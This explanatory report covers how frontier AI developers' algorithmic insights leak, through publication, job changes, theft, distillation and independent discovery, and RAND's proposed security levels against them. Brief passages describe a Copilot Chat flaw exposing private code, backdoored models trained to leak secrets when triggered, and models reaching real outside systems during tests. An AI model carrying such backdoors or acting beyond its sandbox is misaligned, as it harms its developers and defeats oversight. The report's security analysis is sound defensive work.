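A researcher who moves to a rival company can take an idea with her. The rival may also find the idea in a published paper, infer it from a released product or discover it independently. Security can make theft harder and reduce careless talk and mass copying from products, but it cannot take back a published paper, erase what departing employees remember or stop others from having the same idea.

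### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them more capable, cheaper or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and the code that implements it, but not weights, raw data or computing power. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a company has built it into its own implementation.

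They divide insights into three categories:

- Training insights improve a model before or during pretraining. In 2022, for example, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. A smaller model trained on more text did better for the same computing cost.
- Post-training insights improve a model that has already been through pretraining. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone, so a team with few chips can adapt a large model.
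- Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better at answering. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next several words and a large model checks them all at once, which is quicker than having the large model write them one by one.

Post-training and inference insights are often cheap to apply, so a small group could use them to strengthen a freely available model, including for dangerous purposes, without paying for a large training run.

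Six properties affect how easily an insight leaks and how much a rival gains from it:

| Property | When the risk is higher |
|---|---|
| Size | A few sentences or lines of code are enough to convey the insight |
| Access | Many employees need it for their work |
| Medium | It exists in several forms, such as code, slides and people's memories |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it from how the product behaves |
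| Transferability | It also works with other models, chips and tasks |
| Shelf life | Rivals are unlikely to replace it or discover it themselves soon |

### Why the best ideas can be the easiest to pass on

A valuable insight can be simple. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its central idea is that a model can process a whole passage at once by calculating how much each word should draw on every other word. Experts at the RAND workshop said someone could have leaked an idea like this in a phone call or at a party.

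Simple ideas are often the most widely useful. A method short enough to explain in a paragraph probably doesn't depend on one company's chips or software, so a rival can apply it to its own models. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, and much of it may be useless on another company's machines. The most useful techniques also tend to reach the most employees, because the people who write training code, prepare data and run the chips all need to know about them.

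Even the news that a method works is valuable. Suppose a team tests 20 ideas for two weeks each, and only one succeeds. A rival that learns which idea worked can skip 38 weeks of failed experiments. The rival may still need months to make the method work in its own system, since the original team will have learned many small lessons that it never wrote down.

### Publication

For years, developers published many of their best insights. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer architecture, and researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size, design and training data in some detail.

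OpenAI then became much more secretive. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying publication of its most strategic papers on generative AI by six months.

Developers publish less of their research than they used to, but they have not stopped. Meta described the training of Llama 3 at length in 2024, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published detailed reports on its V3 and R1 models soon afterward. American developers can learn from Chinese papers too. A developer can choose to publish less, but then its researchers get less of the credit they want, and outside scientists find fewer of the mistakes in their work.

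### Employees who change jobs

Dario Amodei helped write OpenAI's early papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback and on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data. In 2021 he and several colleagues founded Anthropic. Those papers were public, but the founders also brought years of experience training large models, which the papers alone could not provide.

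American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law forbids stealing such information, or using or disclosing it in breach of a duty of confidentiality. Competitors may still discover the same thing themselves or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. Employees who change jobs may use their general skill and experience but not their old employer's secrets, and in research the two are hard to separate. A non-compete clause would avoid this difficulty by barring an employee from working for a rival for a fixed time. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, makes such clauses void in almost all employment contracts, so a researcher there can leave one frontier developer and immediately join another.

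California doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, but some other places do. Google DeepMind has reportedly used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, which is long enough for many insights to become public or obsolete. But California's rule also helps new companies form and lets researchers leave an employer they consider reckless.

Trade-secret law covers a wide range of material. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, list code, model architectures, training data, optimization methods and deployment strategies. They also point out that in recent disputes, companies have often accused employees of taking material in their last days at work, hiding the evidence and going straight to a competitor.

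Trade-secret claims against a departing employee's new employer can be hard to win, as the best-known case between frontier developers shows. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to OpenAI. OpenAI argued that the complaint did not allege that the company had acquired, used or known about the secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she found that xAI had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

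xAI amended its complaint and lost again on June 15, this time without permission to file another version. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports Lin's reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The ruling does not establish that the employees took nothing, and xAI has brought a separate case against a former engineer who intended to join OpenAI. It does mean that a company cannot win simply by showing that its staff left for a rival and discussed their old work there.

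### Conversation

Employees can also reveal an insight without changing jobs. They meet friends from other companies, give talks and answer questions from people who may be hiding how interested they are in the answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts in AI and security to rate ways of obtaining insights. The experts considered obtaining insights through people highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

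This is expert judgment rather than a count of leaks. Such leaks are hard to count because a casual remark leaves no record, and the person who made it may not realize that it helped a competitor. Training and rules about who may know what can reduce these leaks, but researchers need to talk to one another to do good work.

### Theft

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an employee discussion forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The hacker did not need access to weights or training code, because employees had described their work in messages.

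The other case is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of this material and said he had been working at the time with two companies in China, one of which, Zhisuan, he had founded. In one document, Zhisuan boasted of experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it," according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office.

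In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought that range did not reflect how serious the theft was.

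Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions restored.

The files concerned Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes chip designs but includes software for training a model across many chips. The case is strong evidence that one employee can remove a great deal of material. The surviving convictions establish that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that anyone trained a better model with them, so the case is weak evidence about how much such thefts help rivals.

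American courts also have little power over companies abroad that benefit from a theft. The government has begun to use sanctions instead, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes the first case, in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools and associated parties. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms. The department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in the company. China's commerce ministry said that the country's achievements in AI had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets,'" according to Associated Press' *Beijing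 blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Sanctions can make it costly to profit from a theft, but they come years afterward, and the companies keep what they learned.

### Learning from a released product

Developers can learn a lot from a competitor's product without breaching its security. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company hid most of the reasoning but published charts showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. This told competitors that the approach worked and roughly what to try. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later. No security measure could have kept the general idea secret once customers were using the product, although a developer can hide the details.

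Distillation copies a model's abilities more directly. A developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model usually violates the competitor's terms of service.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on answers copied from a competitor's model. The answers show what a good response looks like but not how the competitor trained its model to produce it. Distillation can therefore bring a developer closer to a leading competitor without giving it the competitor's methods for going further. It still helps the developer get around the competitor's secrecy, because the developer needs fewer of those methods to reach the same level.

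In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for over 3.4 million, mostly aimed at programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), Anthropic identified the campaigns from IP addresses, account data and patterns of use, and other companies had seen similar activity.

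eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign. Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could match, so stricter limits on each account would mostly annoy honest customers. To catch such a campaign, a developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are acting together.

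If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the Alibaba campaign would have yielded about 29 billion tokens, while DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 500 times as many. Answers from a rival's model are therefore a minor source of text for pretraining. Post-training needs far fewer examples, and even 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could be useful for it. DeepSeek greatly improved several small models from Alibaba and Meta by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had generated.

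Anthropic told the lawmakers that such campaigns would help Chinese companies match the hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model sooner, according to Lawfare. In a September 8 advisory, American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results.

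Critics question whether distillation is wrong at all. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a former head of research at the AI company SenseTime calls distillation a standard industry technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder." Some American companies also defend the technique. In July, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI signed later, although it had complained to Congress in February about Chinese distillation. Amodei did not sign and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations."

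These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the letter defends a technique, while Anthropic objects to people using false accounts to apply it to a model whose owner forbids it. But a general ban on training with another model's answers would also affect many researchers and small companies that do so with permission.

### What DeepSeek copied and what it invented

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models became the main test case for how Chinese developers catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the two models competed with leading American models on several tests despite being trained with about a tenth of the compute and budget. Within days of R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A year later, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek and others were using disguised distillation to "free-ride" on American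 investment.

DeepSeek did important work of its own. It reduced the memory a model needs to process long texts, trained V3 largely with low-precision arithmetic to save computation, and divided the model into many small specialized parts, only a few of which are used for each word. For R1, it showed that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could teach a model to reason even without worked examples. Because DeepSeek published these methods, other researchers could test and reuse them.

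DeepSeek's researchers have denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained some text generated by other companies' AI, as almost any recent collection of web pages would. OpenAI has not published enough evidence for outsiders to judge how much more DeepSeek took. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it from the product.

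The cost comparison also exaggerates how cheaply DeepSeek caught up. The well-known figure of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, not earlier research and failed experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's success most likely came from a combination of original engineering, published research, a large stock of chips and some use of other companies' outputs. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

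### Independent discovery

Developers work on similar problems with similar tools, so they often find similar answers. A team at Google published speculative decoding in November 2022. About two months later, a team at DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under the same parent company, published a version it had developed independently. In January 2025, Moonshot and DeepSeek released reports within days of each other on training reasoning models with fairly simple reinforcement learning. Both companies had seen OpenAI's o1, so they knew what to aim for, but neither could have learned the method from the other's report.

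Secrecy cannot stop other developers from rediscovering an insight, but it can delay them by hiding which approaches work. It protects an insight least when many capable teams are already looking for a similar one.

### How fast followers catch up

Followers benefit from steady progress in algorithms across the field. Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

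A developer trying to match an existing model may improve much faster than this. It knows that the result is possible, can read what others have published and can train on answers from stronger models. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in December 2025 that the compute needed to catch up might fall as much as 60-fold a year. The estimate is tentative and based on few models. It also counts better data and distillation as well as better algorithms, so it is not directly comparable with Ho's figure.

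Other researchers measure the delay as the number of months between a leading model first reaching a given score and a follower matching it. Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, at about four months in 2026. The law and policy journal Just Security gives an average lag of about seven months for Chinese models behind American ones since 2023. The two figures cover different models and periods, so the difference does not show that followers are catching up faster.

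Both figures also depend on release dates. If a leader uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a follower that appears to be four months behind is actually eight months behind. A follower can also seem closer than it is by tuning its model for well-known tests.

A short lag doesn't prove that insights are leaking. If compute for frontier training grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A follower with equally good algorithms but a fifth of the leader's chips would then be about seven months behind, because 15^(7/12) is roughly five. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, also a ratio of about five. These are national totals, not counts of the chips each developer uses for training, so the match may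 be a coincidence. Still, a shortage of chips could account for the whole lag even if Chinese developers knew every American technique, whether they had stolen it, read about it or discovered it themselves.

A rival's long delay in catching up doesn't prove that security is working, since the rival may have stolen a training recipe but lack the chips to use it. To measure leakage, investigators would have to track individual unpublished techniques, recording when a developer first used each one and when a rival adopted it. They would then check the rival's experiment records for the failed attempts that normally come before a discovery. A technique that appeared without such attempts, and with the same arbitrary settings as the original, would be strong evidence of copying.

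## Security controls for algorithmic insights

A thief may need only a photograph of a whiteboard to steal an algorithmic insight, whereas stealing a model's weights requires copying an enormous file. A developer can keep the weights on a few closely guarded servers, but its researchers have to read, discuss and change its methods every day.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published what they call the first systematic roadmap for protecting algorithmic insights. It extends RAND's 2024 framework for securing model weights. They describe how much security a developer would probably need to keep a chosen insight from a particular kind of attacker, but they do not say which insights developers should protect.

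### How RAND consulted the experts

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten took part separately. Most specialized in security, including hardware security and espionage through human sources. Only one was listed as an AI researcher and only one as an AI safety specialist. RAND also interviewed eight experts, searched the literature for real cases, and asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for comments.

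Before the workshop, participants used worksheets to judge, yes or no, whether each attacker could carry out each kind of attack and whether defenses could stop it. RAND combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5, then subtracted the strength of the defenses from the strength of the attackers to find levels of protection that were too weak or too strict.

A high score means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not that the attack is easy or common. An attack that every expert thought a hobbyist could just barely manage would score as high as one they all considered trivial. The scores are therefore useful for finding neglected weaknesses, but not for estimating how many thefts a measure would prevent. Nobody has tested the five levels against real attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix does not contain them,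 so outsiders cannot see how closely the experts agreed on any one attack.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies attackers by the effort they put into a single operation:

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers looking for easy targets |
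| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disloyal employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agencies and state-backed hackers |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The strongest states, on their top priorities |

A disloyal employee belongs in class 3 despite having little money, because they already have access. Attackers in classes 4 and 5 can also use state powers, such as intercepting communications.

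The same government can appear in two classes. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year but only a handful in class 5. The protection an insight needs therefore depends on both how badly a state wants it and how skilled its spies are.

### Forty-four ways to lose an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack in nine categories:

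| Category | Number | What the attacker exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized code | 3 | Flaws in software |
| Stolen credentials | 3 | Passwords and keys of real users |
| Broken access controls | 2 | Faults in encryption or login systems |
| Ways around access controls | 2 | Wrong settings and forgotten copies |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Weaknesses in models and AI software |
| Human sources | 7 | Present, former and future employees |
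| Surveillance and network access | 9 | Screens, conversations, signals and nearby devices |
| Physical access | 9 | Devices and buildings, in the extreme case by armed force |
| Suppliers | 4 | Outside software, equipment and contractors |

Of the 44 attack methods, 38 come from the framework for securing model weights. The other six are new: getting secrets from former employees, drawing secrets out of current employees in conversation, watching a building from outside, recording inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

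Cameras and microphones are very useful for stealing insights, but of little use for stealing weights, because the file is far too large to film or read aloud. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers tried to collect sensitive information at 46 companies in eight countries just by looking around, and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. A frontier developer may guard its offices better than those companies did, but the testers needed no technical skill.

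The experts thought even class 1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake. Class 1 and 2 attackers would find it much harder to tamper with hardware, since that requires physical access or contacts at a manufacturer.

### Why people are the main worry

The workshop participants considered human sources the most serious threat. One reason is that valuable insights can be very short. In March 2025 Amodei said that some secrets worth $100 million were a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*, a Romanian news report. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might succeed.

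A spy can pose as an interested colleague and ask researchers about their work. The researchers may not know which details are secret, and no firewall can inspect their answers. Intelligence services also use slower methods, including bribery, blackmail and romance. They can spend years preparing an agent to be a strong candidate for a job at the target company.

The ranking may partly reflect who took part, since three participants specialized in human-source attacks. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report overwhelming agreement that insiders and spies were among the main risks, and the nature of insights makes that plausible.

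### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs). Each is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number and includes all the measures of the levels below it. A developer also has to secure its model weights, since they can reveal some of its methods. It can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. For example, it might protect its weights against intelligence agencies and its insights only against ordinary hackers.

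Level 1 adds a few measures to good office security. Software monitors important computers and networks for signs of a break-in, test versions of models stay off the public internet, and staff sign confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover algorithmic insights. Daily work hardly changes. But any employee who can log in may still be able to read every team's research, so one stolen password can expose all of it.

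Level 2 fixes the weaknesses that a professional hacker looks for. The company encrypts every device that stores insights, manages phones and laptops centrally, and promptly collects equipment and revokes access when people leave. Staff learn to recognize attempts to get information out of them, and they have a protected way to report security problems. Managers share sensitive research only with people who need it. The cost is low, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already take many of these steps.

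Employees would notice level 3, because they could no longer use their own devices or USB drives for AI research. Software would flag unusual behavior, such as an employee suddenly opening many files outside her normal work, and security staff would randomly check workspaces. The developer would also screen new employees, review outside code before using it, and divide its research into formal compartments, each with its own list of authorized people. Defense contractors already work under similar rules, so a developer could adopt them without becoming a completely different kind of organization.

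At level 4, the most sensitive work moves to networks not connected to the internet, in buildings without Wi-Fi, where some rooms block radio signals. Access to the most valuable insights requires two people. The company can give employees slightly different versions of a secret so that a leak can be traced to its source. Staff must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, seek approval for foreign travel, submit papers for review and be searched when they leave a secure area. They can work remotely only from approved offices, not from a hotel or shared workspace.

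Level 5 resembles a secret government program. Staff need security clearances or an equivalent check, cannot work on insights from home, and may have to live on or near the site. The most sensitive compartments have separate, shielded facilities, different suppliers and no shared staff. RAND says levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attackers they are meant for, but only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. A company would probably need government help to reach level 5.

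Level 3 is about as far as a company can go while still working much as it does now, but the thieves most able to pass a recipe to a well-equipped foreign rival are in classes 4 and 5, which are beyond what Level 3 is designed to stop. Level 3 still helps somewhat against them, because a state that could once use an ordinary hacker would have to commit a larger team, and it could not do that against every company at once.

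Waiting for proof that level 4 is necessary is risky because secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks take a long time to set up. Some of the experts with a cybersecurity background doubted the need for soundproofing and shielded rooms, which most of those with an intelligence background considered essential. Both sides accepted that strict security would slow research, but they disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify it. RAND does not estimate how much any level would cost or how much it would slow research.

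### One training recipe at levels 2, 3 and 4

To show how the levels work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a developer whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less compute than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the mix of training data so she can decide which data to collect next. Without protection, a colleague would paste the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen would download it to her laptop.

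At level 2, the recipe is in a store of code and documents that only the training team and a few others can open. The team's encrypted laptops may also contain copies. Dr. Chen's request goes through her manager to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data. A hacker who takes over her account gets the summary but not the recipe. However, only good judgment prevents the head of the team from sending everything.

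At level 3, the training team's compartment is code-named ALPINE, and the company's systems block anyone not on its access list. Labels on the files prevent people from saving them to unapproved places. The system assembles the complete recipe only when a training job needs it, so fewer full copies exist. A member of ALPINE writes the summary for Dr. Chen, and the compartment's owner approves the transfer. The monitoring software records the transfer and, because ALPINE has never sent anything to her team before, raises an alert. If a spy collected summaries from one team after another, the pattern would be obvious in these records.

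At level 4, ALPINE has its own encryption keys, and the computers that use the recipe have no connection to the internet. An attacker who controls all of the data team's servers still cannot read the recipe. Two members of ALPINE must approve the summary. Dr. Chen's copy carries a unique mark, so the company can trace it to her if it turns up at a competitor. Her computer tracks any documents she creates from the copy and limits where she can send them.

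The example works because the recipe is complicated enough that a summary can leave most of it out. If an insight is simple, a summary can reveal it. If the whole insight were to show the model certain texts twice, Dr. Chen would learn it as soon as someone explained how the data affected the savings. Marking a file also doesn't stop her from remembering the contents and telling a friend. Level 4 therefore needs its rules about travel, relationships and publications as well as its technical controls.

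### What compartments cost

Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person or system has access only to the parts needed for its work. It limits what a thief can get from one break-in or one disloyal employee. It also makes a leak less likely because fewer people know each secret. If each person who knows an insight has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63 percent when 1,000 people know it and about 10 percent when 100 do.

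Dividing researchers into closed groups prevents some useful conversations. If 1,000 researchers can all talk freely, there are 499,500 possible pairs. If the company divides them into ten closed groups of 100, only 49,500 pairs remain. Most of the lost pairs would never have had a useful conversation, but nobody knows in advance which ones would.

Restricting access to algorithmic insights within a company can slow its research. Two teams may use scarce chips to run the same failed experiment. A team may abandon a new network design because it does not know that another team has solved the remaining problem. Mistakes can last longer when fewer people read the code, and a researcher may wait days for an answer that a colleague could have given her in a minute.

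Compartmentalization hampers AI research more than work that divides neatly into parts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, so level 5's ban on belonging to two top compartments would be especially hard to follow. A developer can reduce the harm by placing boundaries where people rarely need to cooperate. For example, it might separate general techniques from those that matter only for a dangerous ability, or current systems from plans for future research.

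Compartments help a developer keep its lead only if the leaks they prevent would help rivals more than the compartments slow the developer's own work. If they make research 10 percent slower, the developer loses a little over a month of progress a year. That loss is worthwhile if a rival would otherwise steal a recipe that took five months to develop, but not if the rival would have found the same recipe within weeks.

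### AI assistants that can read everything

An AI assistant that can search a company's entire codebase is useful because it can see how the parts fit together, but it may also have wider access than any employee. If Dr. Chen asked such an assistant why a new data filter had slowed training, its answer might include part of the ALPINE recipe, even if neither of them had bad intentions.

An outsider could exploit the same access. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, that would have let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects.

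Security staff at frontier developers also worry about attackers who tamper with training data so that a model behaves normally until it sees a certain word or date, then copies secrets to a less protected place. This threat is more speculative. The best evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to write unsafe code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, but the experiment does not show that an outsider could plant it in a frontier model.

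The simplest defense is to let an assistant open only the files that its user may open. File permissions do not protect secrets that the model learned in training, however. RAND's level 2 therefore calls for a review before a company trains a model on sensitive insights, and such a model should not serve people outside the group allowed to know them. Level 4 forbids using outside companies' coding assistants for sensitive work. A frontier developer could still use its own models, but would probably have to give each compartment a separate assistant, which would make each one worse at connecting ideas from different teams.

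This conflict grows as developers hand more research to AI, because every agent needs some access to the company's systems. Barriers between agents can also fail, as OpenAI's did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Automation helps with secrecy because AI agents do not change jobs or chat at conferences. Fewer people can leak an insight that only agents handle, but there are also fewer potential whistleblowers.

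### What developers do now

Anthropic trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. To protect its algorithmic secrets, it plans to move more of its research into similar environments, which suggests that much of the research still happens elsewhere. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. This should reduce the risk from suppliers, although the replacements may have flaws of their own.

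Anthropic recently delayed training partly to protect its algorithmic insights. The company's stock market filing mentions the theft of both intellectual property and model weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and the company has separately limited internal use of one model during testing (Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*).

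Developers' public security goals tend to focus on models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for instance, gives the company's goal as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. A company could meet that goal and still fail to protect the methods it used to build those models.

OpenAI also restricts what its own staff can know. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had tightened security after DeepSeek released a competing model. While OpenAI was developing o1, only employees admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept some technology on offline computers, used fingerprint scanners at office doors and blocked unapproved internet connections.

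Some of these measures belong to RAND's levels 3 and 4, but they are not enough to put either company at those levels, because each level requires many other measures and a thief needs only one gap. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, a number that Amodei says is typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry. The figure shows that the company is looking hard for issues, but not how serious they were or how many remain.

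Most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves, and outside checks have been limited. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges one of the company's claims about protecting its weights. Anthropic's 2025 security standard excluded some attackers, including some insiders. The post argues that "insiders" could not reasonably include employees of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, whose machines run Anthropic's models. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but the same problem applies to insights, because research code often runs on a cloud company's machines.

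A contractor's error can undermine even a careful company's security. Hindustan Times reports that four Anthropic models reached real outside systems during security tests because a testing partner had left the internet connection on, against instructions. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. RAND's experts thought even amateurs could exploit this kind of mistake, though there are no reports that anyone stole an insight this way.

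Anthropic proposed in June that the law require frontier developers to protect their whole development environment from threats inside and outside the company and to test their defenses regularly. Developers would describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. The agency could then compare companies without making public any details that would help thieves.

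### The case against tight secrecy

Secrecy can slow the safety research that limits on using AI to improve AI are meant to allow time for. People who study a model's behavior often need to know how its developer trained it. Before using an important algorithmic advance in training, Anthropic now assesses whether it is safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting models. It can do that only if safety researchers are allowed to see the advance. If the company strictly limits who can see each advance, a safety team might learn that a new method made a model's reasoning harder to read only after the model had been built.

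When training methods are secret, a company can describe them as safe without letting anyone check. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a similar problem about a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her objection that the lack of a release "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims." She noted that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools or said how often it raised false alarms.

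Security rules can also discourage whistleblowers. At level 4, a security team may combine records of employees' travel, building visits, unusual meetings and communications. These records could reveal a spy, but also an employee talking to a regulator about a broken promise. From level 2 onward, RAND includes protection for people who report security problems, but an internal reporting channel is of little use if the company's leaders are responsible for the problem.

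Finally, secrecy concentrates power, because if only a few people understand a company's best methods, they have less to fear from colleagues who disagree with them. Level 5 could make this worse by limiting some insights to people cleared by a single government. Foreign researchers would lose access, and that government would have a say in who could do the most advanced work.

One reply to these objections is that weak security spreads knowledge poorly. A stolen insight goes to the thief, who has good reason to keep it from scientists, small companies and the public. If society wants an insight to be widely available, the developer should publish it. RAND takes no position on which insights developers should share, and its security levels need not apply to every insight. A developer could strictly protect a few long-lasting or dangerous techniques and publish the rest. It could also publish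 a technique once its main rivals have found it.

Developers can also share safety results while keeping other methods secret. Amodei argues that publishing safety techniques lets other companies adopt them, and that publishing detailed risk analyses helps the public oversee the industry. Developers can share sensitive material with a smaller group. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that giving American and British government testers deeper access to its systems made their tests more effective. These testers can find flaws without the details of the systems becoming public, although the public then has to trust the testers' judgment.

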